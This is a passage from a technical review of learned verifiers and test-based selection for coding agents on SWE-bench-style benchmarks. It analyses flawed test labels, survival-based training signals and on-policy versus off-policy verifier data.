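Generating more tests can also improve results more than making more repair attempts. In an experiment with fewer generated tests, going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs are usually much cheaper than repair attempts.

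### Later results for and against the hybrid

Together AI used the same method for DeepSWE, an agent that resolves 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. Hybrid selection raised this to 57.9% with eight attempts and 59.0% with 16. A perfect selector would have reached 71.0% with 16. Either kind of verifier alone added more than 10 points, but the hybrid did significantly better. This supports the earlier result with a stronger agent, but it is not independent evidence because Jain and a co-author of R2E-Gym also trained DeepSWE's verifiers.

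Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) independently reran the hybrid workflow in *LatentSift*, with 16 attempts per task. They kept the half that the learned verifier scored highest, applied both sets of tests, and used the learned scores to choose among the attempts that remained. DeepSWE's agent reached 59.3%, almost exactly the published figure. R2E-Gym's agent reached 46.6%, below the 49.4% that Jain and colleagues reported for 16 attempts, perhaps because Han and colleagues generated only one set of tests per task. R2E-Gym's agent rose to 49.7% when they used DeepSWE's learned verifier instead, so the quality of the learned verifier still matters.

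The first step of the workflow uses a lot of tokens for what it adds. With DeepSWE, generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task and verifying them took over a million, mostly because the verifier read every trajectory. Han and colleagues tried keeping the half of the attempts with the fewest steps. This gave 47.6% with R2E-Gym's agent, slightly better than filtering with the learned verifier, and 58.4% with DeepSWE's, slightly worse. Their own filter compares the agent's internal states, saved while it worked, with those from past successes and failures, so it does not reread the trajectories. With DeepSWE, it cut verification tokens by 62% and gave 60.1%.

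Better learned verifiers weaken the case for running tests. In the comparison by Shum and colleagues, SWE-RM beat DeepSWE's generated tests by 7.4 points without running anything. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter verifier that predicts a test report instead of running the tests. Choosing among eight attempts, it raised an agent's result from 55.0% to 68.2%, while R2E-Gym's learned verifier reached 59.4% on the same attempts. The predicted report is based partly on what the paper calls the evaluation context. If that includes the benchmark's own tests, the prediction relied on information that would not be available for an open issue.

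Neither result shows that tests are redundant. R2E-Gym's tests were no better than its learned verifier, yet adding them to it gained 8.2 points because the two made different mistakes. Stronger learned verifiers leave less room for such a gain, and its size depends on how often tests fail the wrong patches these verifiers still rate highly.

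## Where the training labels come from and how they go wrong

For most trained verifiers, the training labels come from running the fail-to-pass tests on each attempted solution. These labels can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong patch that passes because the tests are too weak to expose its fault. A false negative is a correct patch that fails because the tests require one particular solution.

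### Tests that accept wrong patches

One issue in SWE-bench Verified requires Django to give the PostgreSQL client a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the developers' fix converts the password with `str()`. Their test uses only the password `secret`, which is already a string. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches by leading agents that left out the conversion. All 25 passed the test, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

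To find out how common this is, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write extra tests for the benchmark. Some tests ran lines near the fix that the existing tests never reached. Others targeted faulty versions of the developers' fix that GPT-5 had written to pass the existing tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

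Some of the added tests were also faulty. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which an added test was tied to details of the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

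An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), ran the projects' own tests on patches from three agents. It found that 7.8% of all the patches counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified but failed the developers' test suite. It also found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, which is a weaker sign of error because two correct solutions can differ in ways the issue doesn't specify.

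### Tests that reject correct patches

Another task in the benchmark is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. A patch that solves the problem without defining a function of that name crashes the tests before they check anything.

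OpenAI gave this example in its February 2026 audit, along with a SymPy task whose tests cover three bugs although its description mentions only one. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for behaviour outside the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

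The audit selected tasks that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, even though human reviewers had already screened all 500 once. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. That figure covers both kinds of mistake, and the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

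Verifiers learn from training collections, which get much less scrutiny than benchmarks. A task usually enters a collection once its tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, which supplied the data for Pan and colleagues' verifier and part of the data for SWE-RM. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. Whenever either model flagged a check as possibly too strict, agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on those patches.

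Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Zhang and colleagues then looked for false positives among 1,854 different passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks that had passed the first check. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained unclear.

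Both rates depend partly on language models' judgments of what is reasonable. Two of the authors checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 disputed checks demanded something that neither the issue nor the repository settles. Of 15 supposedly wrong patches, one author judged 10 to be wrong and the other judged 12 to be wrong. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower, but they would still be high for data that serves as a verifier's ground truth.

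### Lucky passes are mostly not wrong labels

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reach a passing patch. It covers 1,136 passing attempts at 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks by OpenHands agents built on eight models. For each attempt, its software merges other passing attempts at the same task into a map of known routes to a solution. The software then scores the attempt on how much of the map the attempt covers and how steadily it moves from exploring the code to editing it and checking the result. A passing attempt with a low score is a "lucky pass".

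By this measure 122 of the attempts, or 10.7%, were lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and ten of the tasks accounted for 63.1% of the cases. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 by rules applied to the same signals:

| Type of lucky pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Apparently incomplete implementation | 41 |
| Short attempt with no checking | 19 |
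| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 10.7% should not be added to the false positives, because the score describes how an attempt reached its patch rather than the patch itself. Only the 41 apparently incomplete implementations, 3.6% of all passing attempts, suggest that the tests accepted wrong patches. That evidence is indirect, because the software infers incompleteness from low overlap with other solutions.

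If a verifier is meant to judge correctness, a correct patch should be labeled YES even if the agent took forty clumsy steps to produce it. Such examples probably help, because they discourage the verifier from treating a tidy trajectory as proof of success. Lucky passes do more harm when used to fine-tune an agent, because the agent learns to imitate the whole trajectory, including blind retries.

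### What random label errors do to the scores

Suppose that tests reject a correct patch with probability FN and accept a wrong one with probability FP, whatever the task or patch. Take a group of attempts that look alike to the verifier, and let p be the share of them that are really correct. The share with a YES label is then:

`labelled YES = (1 − FN) × p + FP × (1 − p) = FP + (1 − FN − FP) × p`

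Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula. With FN at 0.1 and FP at 0.2, it gives:

| Really correct | Labelled YES |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 27% |

The order of the attempts is unchanged, as it is whenever FN and FP add up to less than 1. A verifier that learned these labels perfectly would rank attempts the same way as one trained on true labels, so neither AUC nor selection would get worse.

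Its calibration would suffer, because attempts that succeed 10% of the time would score 0.27. Anyone who knew the two error rates could correct the scores by solving the formula for p, which here gives (0.27 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.1. But the distortion is hard to notice, because if the benchmark's tests have the same error rates as the training tests, the scores will match the benchmark's labels and ECE will be close to zero. The ECE figures for SWE-RM and competing models likewise measure calibration against test results rather than actual correctness.

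Random errors also slow learning, though more data can make up for that. The errors shrink every difference between groups of attempts, here by 30%, so the verifier needs roughly twice as many examples to detect a difference equally well.

### Why errors that follow a pattern do more damage

More data does not help when the label errors are systematic. For example, one task might have fair tests while another has tests that reject 90% of correct patches because they require a function name the task never mentions. If 30% of attempts at the first task and 90% of attempts at the second are correct, 30% of the first group but only 9% of the second get YES labels. The group with more correct patches gets the smaller share of YES labels, so the verifier learns to give correct patches low scores on issues like the second one.

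If label error rates are the same for all attempts at a task, the errors don't change how those attempts are ranked or which one is chosen. But they distort comparisons between tasks, which matter when applying a fixed threshold for accepting patches or filtering a large collection of trajectories.

But error rates also differ between attempts at the same task. One issue in SWE-Gym is a request for the data library pandas to warn users that a certain kind of input will stop working. It doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined a batch of eight attempts at this task, all of which added a warning. The two that passed used the developers' sentence, and four of the others failed only because of their wording. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to prefer the developers' wording over equally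 good alternatives.

False positives can follow a pattern too. The Django test always passes a patch that omits `str()`, so a hundred such attempts would all be wrongly labeled as correct.

Menon and colleagues show that the best possible YES or NO verdict can be the same as with perfect labels even when error rates vary from example to example. This holds if, for any given kind of attempt, the label is equally likely to be wrong whether the attempt is correct or not, and that chance is always below one half. The ranking of attempts can still change. If 90% of the attempts in one group are correct and each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the group is labeled YES 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. A second group with 70% correct attempts and no label errors is labeled YES 70% of the time. The best verdict for both groups is still YES, but a selector that ranks by these labels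 would pick from the second group, where fewer attempts are correct.

Some uneven label errors don't change the ranking, for example if they are most common where the outcome is most uncertain and meet some further conditions. Tired human annotators plausibly make errors like this, but tests are a poor fit because their mistakes depend on what the developers happened to write when they fixed the bug.

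### Dropping the tasks that no attempt solved

Shum and colleagues knew that the labels for SWE-RM were noisy. They collected over 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable, and discarded every task with no successful attempts, reasoning that such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. They expected a large and varied dataset to compensate for the remaining noise, which is optimistic if the errors are systematic rather than random.

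The audit of SWE-Gym supports their explanation. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 tasks and had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each one eight times. Of the 77 tasks it never solved, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the 435 tasks it solved at least once.

A task that is never solved is more likely to be faulty if agents have made more attempts at it. In the larger pool from which this sample was drawn, Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks 16 further attempts with a bigger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 34% of those solved at least once. The agents used to generate SWE-RM's data, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder-Max, were probably stronger than a 9-billion-parameter model, so SWE-RM's filter may have discarded fewer sound tasks.

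The filter still discards useful examples, both from hard tasks with fair tests, where every failure is correctly labelled, and from tasks with unfair tests, where some attempts really are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found 29 tasks on which they could switch off every disputed check, and re-ran the tests on 864 failed attempts. Only 31% then passed, so most had also failed for some other reason. A verifier particularly needs to recognise plausible failures on hard tasks, because correct patches are rarest there. Shum and colleagues report experiments that vary the amount, balance and sources of the data but not this filter, so its net effect on SWE-RM is unknown.

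The tasks the filter keeps may matter more than those it removes. In the 512-task sample, 85 of the 142 tasks with unfair tests had at least one success, so the filter would have kept them. These include tasks like the pandas one, where some correct attempts pass and others fail because of an arbitrary detail.

Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences for agents, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B with the tests as the reward. Each training set had 512 tasks, and the results are averages over three runs:

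| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Auditing improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points, while dropping the never-solved tasks brought no consistent gain. The results of the audited and original runs overlap on each benchmark, but every audited run gained more than every original run when the two benchmarks are averaged.

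The same filter should help a verifier more than it helped these agents. The agents were trained with GRPO, which rewards each attempt only relative to the average for its task. If all eight attempts at a task are labeled as failures, the agent learns nothing from them, so removing such tasks removes almost no misinformation. A YES/NO verifier learns from each label separately, and eight correct patches labeled NO would give it eight wrong examples to learn from.

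Flawed tasks can be repaired instead of dropped. Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue without including the solution. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 154 of these tasks eight times each, both before and after the repair, and an average of 2.1 more attempts per task succeeded afterward. The whole audit cost at least $1.30 per task. The repairs might also help verifiers, because the added requirement lets them predict the label from the text instead of learning an arbitrary preference.

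False positives, wrong patches that pass the tests, are harder to remove. New tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches from training. Adding these tests to the audited set did not detectably change the trained agents' scores, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so the scores could not have shown whether the agents wrote fewer of them.

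### Labels from what users kept

Even perfect tests would miss much of what makes a change acceptable, as METR showed when it found patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would not merge. Wang and colleagues took the labels for the OpenHands critic from what people did with the agent's code in ordinary use.

In ordinary use, a user asks for something, the agent works and reports back, and the user asks for changes. Wang and colleagues divide each conversation into segments, each of which begins with a user's message and ends when the agent says it has finished. A benchmark attempt is a single segment with a test result, which segments of real conversations lack.

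One substitute label is whether the maintainers merged the pull request that the work went into. This label is coarse because every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same one, including a segment whose code the user threw away. It also depends on things outside the agent's control, such as whether a reviewer was available, and a user may have repaired the agent's work before the merge.

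The other substitute, code survival, gives each segment its own label. The logs show which commits a segment produced, and survival is the share of those commits' lines that made it into the final merged change:

`survival = lines of the segment's commits in the merged change / all lines of those commits`

Suppose a user asks for a button that exports a table. In the first segment, the agent commits 40 lines for the button and 10 for an unrequested progress bar. The user then asks the agent to remove the bar and correct a column, and the agent adds 12 lines in the second segment. The merged change contains 34 of the 40 button lines, none of the 10 progress bar lines and all 12 lines from the second segment. The first segment's survival is 34/50, or 0.68, and the second's is 12/12, or 1. The merge label would be 1 for both segments.

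Survival labels can also be wrong. The calculation matches lines by file and text, so renaming a variable or moving a function to another file counts as discarding the agent's work. Faulty code survives if nobody notices the fault before the merge. Wang and colleagues therefore treat survival as a noisy training signal, not a measure of correctness.

The labels are also rare, because many segments produce no commit that can be traced in the logs, and Wang and colleagues leave ambiguous cases unlabeled. Of 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, 5,349 (about 4%) have a survival label and 9,750 have a merge label. In the training set, fewer than 3% of segments have a survival label.

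### Behavioural features for the other 96%

To learn from the remaining segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a reader can recognise in a conversation without knowing how the work turned out. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action three times. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. The other two describe technical breakdowns. OpenAI's o3 annotated every segment without being given data on whether the code survived or was merged.

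The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to predict the features and the outcome together. When a segment has no outcome label, only the feature predictions contribute to the loss. Both predictions come from the same internal representation of the segment, so the model can use what it learns from detecting skipped tests when it predicts success. The training data also included 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym tasks.

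This can work only if the features have something to do with success. On benchmarks they clearly do:

| Feature | Change in success rate, SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 points | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| User asked to undo the work | Not applicable | Not applicable | −13 |

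In real use, most of the links nearly disappear and a few change sign. Agents that got stuck in a loop had slightly better outcomes, perhaps because loops happened on longer jobs that users were committed to finishing. Wang and colleagues write that the same problems generally remain harmful in real use, but their figures support this for only a few features. The annotations may therefore contain as much information about how attempts fail on benchmarks as about what users keep.

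### What the critics predicted and which attempts they chose

Wang and colleagues compared critics trained on three different labels derived from the survival fraction. The first label was YES only if every line survived, the second was YES if at least half did, and the third was the fraction itself, trained with a squared-error loss. The export segment, with a survival fraction of 0.68, would be labeled NO under the first rule, YES under the second and 0.68 under the third.

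They measured AUC on real segments against the kind of outcome each critic had trained on. Selection is measured on the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks with mixed results among the four Sonnet 4.5 and four Opus 4.5 attempts:

| Training labels | AUC, real outcomes | AUC, SWE-bench | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym attempts only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
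| Merge and features | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival as a fraction, and features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
| At least half survived, and features | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Every line survived, and features | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a critic needs real-world data, because the one trained on SWE-Gym could not predict real outcomes and chose worse than chance even on SWE-bench. The failure to predict real outcomes is well supported, at least for a critic of this size and training. But it is doubtful as a general rule that critics trained on benchmark tasks select poorly on benchmarks. The SWE-Gym critic had only 4,238 trajectories to learn from. The critics trained without features had another 4,266 segments with survival labels or 8,203 with merge labels, and those trained with features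 had about 150,000 more segments. SWE-RM learned from around 100,000 trajectories, all on benchmark-style tasks, and improved selection for every agent that Shum and colleagues tried.

The second conclusion is that survival is a better label than merging. With features, the best survival critic has a real-outcome AUC of 0.69 and the merge critic 0.58, but these scores are for two different targets. Without features, the scores are 0.65 and 0.64, and the other two survival critics with features do worse than the merge critic. In selection, survival scores 73.8% and merging 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks.

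The features seem to matter more than which outcome is used as the label. In a comparison of the best versions, adding the features improved selection by 15.0 points with merge labels and 10.2 points with survival labels. The 10.2-point gain amounts to 15 of the 148 tasks, or 3.0 points on the full benchmark. If one critic succeeded where the other failed on a quarter of the 148 tasks, the standard error would be about 4 points, so this gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

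Yet adding features lowered the AUC on real outcomes in three of the four comparisons, all except the one with the strictest survival rule. The features made most of the critics better at a benchmark but worse at predicting what users would keep. This is a strange result for a method meant to close the gap between benchmarks and real outcomes, though it is consistent with the features being only weakly related to those outcomes.

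The spread between the three survival rules is the most puzzling part of the table. The critic trained on the fraction and the one trained on the strictest rule differ by 28.2 points in selection, even though the segments and features are the same.

### From Sonnet to Opus

Results for each agent separately suggest an explanation. These are the gains over random choice, in percentage points, for tasks with mixed outcomes:

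| Training labels | Four Sonnet attempts | Four Opus attempts | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival as a fraction, and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| At least half survived, and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Every line survived, and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Wang and colleagues see evidence here that features help a critic carry over from one agent to another. The critic trained on survival alone was the best judge of Sonnet's attempts but did worse than chance on Opus's, while the best critic with features beat chance on both. But the gains are small. At most 148 tasks had mixed results for Opus, so the 2.6-point gain there amounts to fewer than four tasks, and the critic trained on the "at least half" rule did slightly worse than chance.

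The 15.9-point gain on the combined attempts is much larger than the gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points on each agent's attempts alone would suggest. Having eight candidates instead of four should help a little, but the larger change is that the critic now also chooses between agents. If one agent solved more of these tasks, a critic that happened to give higher scores to its style would gain a lot, even without distinguishing that agent's good attempts from its bad ones. A critic that gave higher scores to the other agent's style would lose a lot. The critic trained on the survival fraction fits this pattern, since it was slightly better than chance on each agent separately but 12.3 points worse than chance on the two together.

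If this is right, much of the difference between the loss functions, and some of the main reported gain, reflects which agent's attempts each critic scored higher. Comparing the critics with a baseline that always submits the stronger agent's attempt would show how much. Repeating the training with several random seeds would also help, because the agent a critic scores higher could easily change from one run to the next.

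### Stopping early and choosing training data

The critic's scores can also reduce the number of attempts needed. With the 0.5 threshold for accepting an attempt, the best critic needed 1.35 attempts per task and gained 17.7 points over random choice, while the survival critic without features needed 1.76 and gained 19.1. The features therefore reduced the number of attempts but did not improve accuracy.

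These gains are hard to reconcile with the selection results. Early stopping raised accuracy by at least 12.8 points with every critic, including those that did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. This could happen if a critic's low scores reliably identify hopeless attempts while its highest scores are uninformative. But the best critic used an average of 1.35 attempts, so it must have accepted the first one at least 65% of the time, and it gained only 8.9 points when choosing between two. The saving in attempts is safer to rely on than the exact gain in accuracy.

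Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose examples for fine-tuning an agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each set contained 3,673 real segments:

| Segments used for fine-tuning | Tasks resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 233 of 500 (46.6%) |
| Random | 231 (46.2%) |
| Highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) |
| Every line survived | 252 (50.4%) |

The agent trained on segments the critic chose resolved six more tasks than the untrained agent and eight more than the agent trained on random segments, but these differences could easily be chance. The agent trained on segments selected by actual survival resolved 19 more tasks than the untrained agent. Some of that advantage may have little to do with segment quality. A segment can have a survival label only if it produced a traceable commit, whereas the random segments came from the whole collection, in which most segments produced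 no traceable commit. A fairer comparison would pick random segments only from those that produced a commit.

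## Training on the agent's own attempts or on those of other models

The attempts used to train a verifier are on-policy if they come from the model it will judge, and off-policy if they come from other models. Off-policy data is often easier to get, because strong models succeed more often and open collections of their attempts already exist. But features that predict success in one model's attempts may be poor predictors in another's.

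In the attempts that Pan and colleagues collected from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shortest of the 491 successes had 13 messages, while at least a quarter of the 5,557 failures had nine or fewer. A verifier trained on these attempts could reject those failures by length alone. Length would not help it detect wrong patches from an agent that always works through 50 messages before submitting.

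### Recognising the model instead of the mistake

If some models in the training data succeed more often than others, a verifier can do well by recognising which model made an attempt. On the same 230 SWE-Gym tasks, with the same settings, Claude succeeded 67 times and GPT-4o 19 times. A verifier trained on all 460 attempts could learn to tell the two models apart by the wording of their reasoning or the names of their test scripts, and score each attempt with its model's success rate, 0.29 for Claude and 0.08 for GPT-4o. These scores would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.67, even though the verifier had not checked any code.

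Such a verifier would be useless for choosing among attempts by a single agent, because they would all get about the same score. If the agent's style varied, the verifier could even make the choice worse by favouring the attempts that were most like Claude's in style. That could happen with Pan and colleagues' own agent, which they fine-tuned on successful attempts by both models.

Using the same ratio of successes to failures for every model fixes this, because the model's identity then can't help predict the label. For example, the training set could keep 67 successes and 67 failures from Claude, and 19 of each from GPT-4o, but this would leave 288 of the 374 failures unused. The ratio doesn't have to be 1:1, as long as it is the same for every model.

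Pan and colleagues did this only in part. They drew equal numbers of successes and failures from the on-policy attempts, and did the same for the off-policy attempts, but they treated GPT-4o and Claude as one group. Claude produced about 14% of that group's successes and 3% of its failures, so random sampling would have left more than four Claude successes for every Claude failure. Recognising Claude would therefore still have helped the verifier predict the label.

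Balancing also doesn't remove the correlation between a trait and success when that correlation holds within each model's attempts. If very short attempts fail regardless of which model makes them, the verifier will still learn to judge by length.

### SWE-Gym's comparison used unequal amounts of data

Pan and colleagues trained three versions of their verifier on different attempts, using full fine-tuning each time, and had each version choose among eight attempts by their fine-tuned Qwen agent:

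| Source of training attempts | Successes available | Successes and failures after balancing | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude (off-policy) | 443 | 886 | Levelled off near 22% |
| The agent itself (on-policy) | 875 | 1,750 | Moderate gain |
| Both | 1,318 | 2,636 | About 27% |

A single attempt by this agent resolves 20.6% of tasks, so the off-policy verifier added very little. The five-point gap between it and the verifier trained on the mixture is probably not due to chance. Two verifiers can get different results only on tasks where at least one of the eight attempts is correct, which is 37.8% of the benchmark. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most 2.8 points, and probably closer to 2.

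The cause of the gap is less clear. Pan and colleagues credit the diversity of the mixture, but the mixture also had three times as many examples as the off-policy set and 1.5 times as many as the on-policy set. They do not mention cutting the sets to the same size. With so little data, the extra examples alone could have produced much of the improvement. Comparing training on 886 off-policy attempts, 886 on-policy attempts, and a mixture of 443 of each would separate the two explanations.

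Training on a mixture of the agent's own attempts and those of other models will probably help, even if the training set is no larger. The agent's own failures contain the kinds of mistakes that the verifier will have to catch. But its successes come mostly from tasks that are easy for it, and a stronger model can supply correct solutions to harder ones.

On-policy data can also work by itself. Pan and colleagues trained two more verifiers using only the agents' own attempts, this time for agents in MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages. Using the verifiers to choose among eight attempts raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Lite from 19.7% to 26.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's from 10.0% to 13.3%. They did not try off-policy data with MoatlessTools, so we can't tell from these results which kind of data is better.

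### SWE-RM's comparison found smaller differences

Shum and colleagues repeated the comparison with two stronger agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Their on-policy data came from the agent under test and their off-policy data from Claude Sonnet 4. The verifiers then chose among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent and measure | On-policy | Off-policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
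| Flash, AUC | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Flash, ECE | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Flash, Best@32 | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Max, AUC | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Max, ECE | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| Max, Best@32 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

For Flash, the mixture gave the best AUC, calibration and selection. For Max, it gave the best AUC, but on-policy data gave better calibration and selection. Shum and colleagues conclude that the mixture offers the best balance and helps a verifier generalise.

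The differences in the selection results are too small to rank the verifiers. The largest is 1.4 points (seven tasks) for Flash and 0.8 points (four tasks) for Max. A seven-task difference would exceed two standard errors only if the two verifiers got different results on no more than about 12 of the 500 tasks, which is unlikely.

The evidence on AUC is somewhat stronger. Each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 despite the 16,000 attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. The standard error of the difference between two verifiers' AUCs is smaller, perhaps 0.01 to 0.015, because the verifiers score the same attempts. The mixture leads by 0.019 to 0.026, so each lead alone is borderline significant. The mixture leads for both agents, but they worked on the same tasks, so the two results are not independent. On-policy and off-policy data differ by 0.007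 for Flash and 0.001 for Max, well within the error.

Some of the calibration differences are too large to be due to which tasks were sampled. For Flash, the mixture's ECE is lower than the others by 0.08 and 0.115. For Max, off-policy data is clearly worse than the other two, but the difference between those two (0.067 and 0.082) could easily be chance. Shum and colleagues give a single result for each version, so it is unclear how much retraining the same verifier would change these figures.

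The success rate in the training data may explain part of the pattern. Before this experiment, Shum and colleagues had settled on two successes for every failure. A verifier trained on that ratio learns to predict a 67% success rate, which is almost exactly Max's actual rate but 15 points above Flash's. This fits the on-policy verifiers' ECE of 0.067 for Max and 0.148 for Flash. But if the mixture had the same ratio, this does not explain its ECE of 0.033 for Flash.

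Off-policy data did much better here than in SWE-Gym, where it barely improved on a single attempt. This may be because Claude Sonnet 4's attempts were more informative or because there were more of them. Shum and colleagues do not give the sizes of the three training sets, so their comparison may have the same weakness as SWE-Gym's.

### Judging stronger or unfamiliar agents

A verifier often has to judge agents released after its training data was collected. Stronger agents may be harder to judge because their mistakes are less obvious. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of answers from 15 models of varying ability. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges accepted nearly all of the correct ones but also more of the wrong ones. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models built a consistent argument on an early mistake. The judges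 were general language models that had not been trained as verifiers, and they did not judge coding agents' trajectories.

Results from repository repair fit this pattern but do not establish it. The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on attempts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. When Shum and colleagues tested it on newer agents, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.164 for OpenHands-LM-32B, 0.223 for Flash and 0.283 for Max, and its selections for Flash and Max were no better than single attempts. Flash succeeds about half the time, which matches the success rate in the verifier's training data, so a change in that rate cannot easily explain the error on Flash. But the verifier's short context window may explain much of it. Selecting attempts with the OpenHands team's critics also improved results less for Opus than for Sonnet, though the differences amounted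 to only a few tasks.

SWE-RM was trained on attempts by Flash, Max and Claude Sonnet 4, but it also selected better among attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B than the earlier verifiers did. Its AUC was 0.748 on OpenHands-LM-32B, compared with 0.783 on Flash and 0.768 on Max, and its ECE was 0.080, compared with about 0.05 on those two. This suggests at most a modest loss from judging an agent it was not trained on, but OpenHands-LM-32B appears to be weaker than the other two agents, so we can't infer from this result how SWE-RM would do on stronger ones.

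The best-controlled evidence comes from outside coding. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained outcome predictors on attempts by three models at customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks. They left out one or two models at a time and tested on new tasks, measuring AUC within each task:

| Predictor trained on | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 (strongest) | Tested on Qwen3-Next-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini (weakest) |
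|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| The two models not under test | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

On average, a predictor trained on one other model's attempts had an AUC of 0.795, and one trained on two other models' attempts had 0.835. Training on the tested model's attempts alone gave about 0.86, so adding a second model closed more than half of the gap. The gain did not come from new tasks, because all the models attempted the same ones. Adding other models' attempts to the tested model's own helped only slightly.

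Judging a stronger model was not especially difficult. AUC fell by an average of 0.06 when predictors trained on a weaker model's attempts judged a stronger model's, and by 0.07 in the other direction. However, each predictor could also compare the attempt with eight labelled attempts at the same task, four successes and four failures, which a verifier working on an open issue would not have. On new kinds of task, the predictors did no better than an untrained version.

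A robotics result shows a sharper loss. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) used verifiers to steer robot-control policies and swapped the verifiers between two policies for the same tasks. None of the swapped verifiers clearly improved performance over the unsteered policy.

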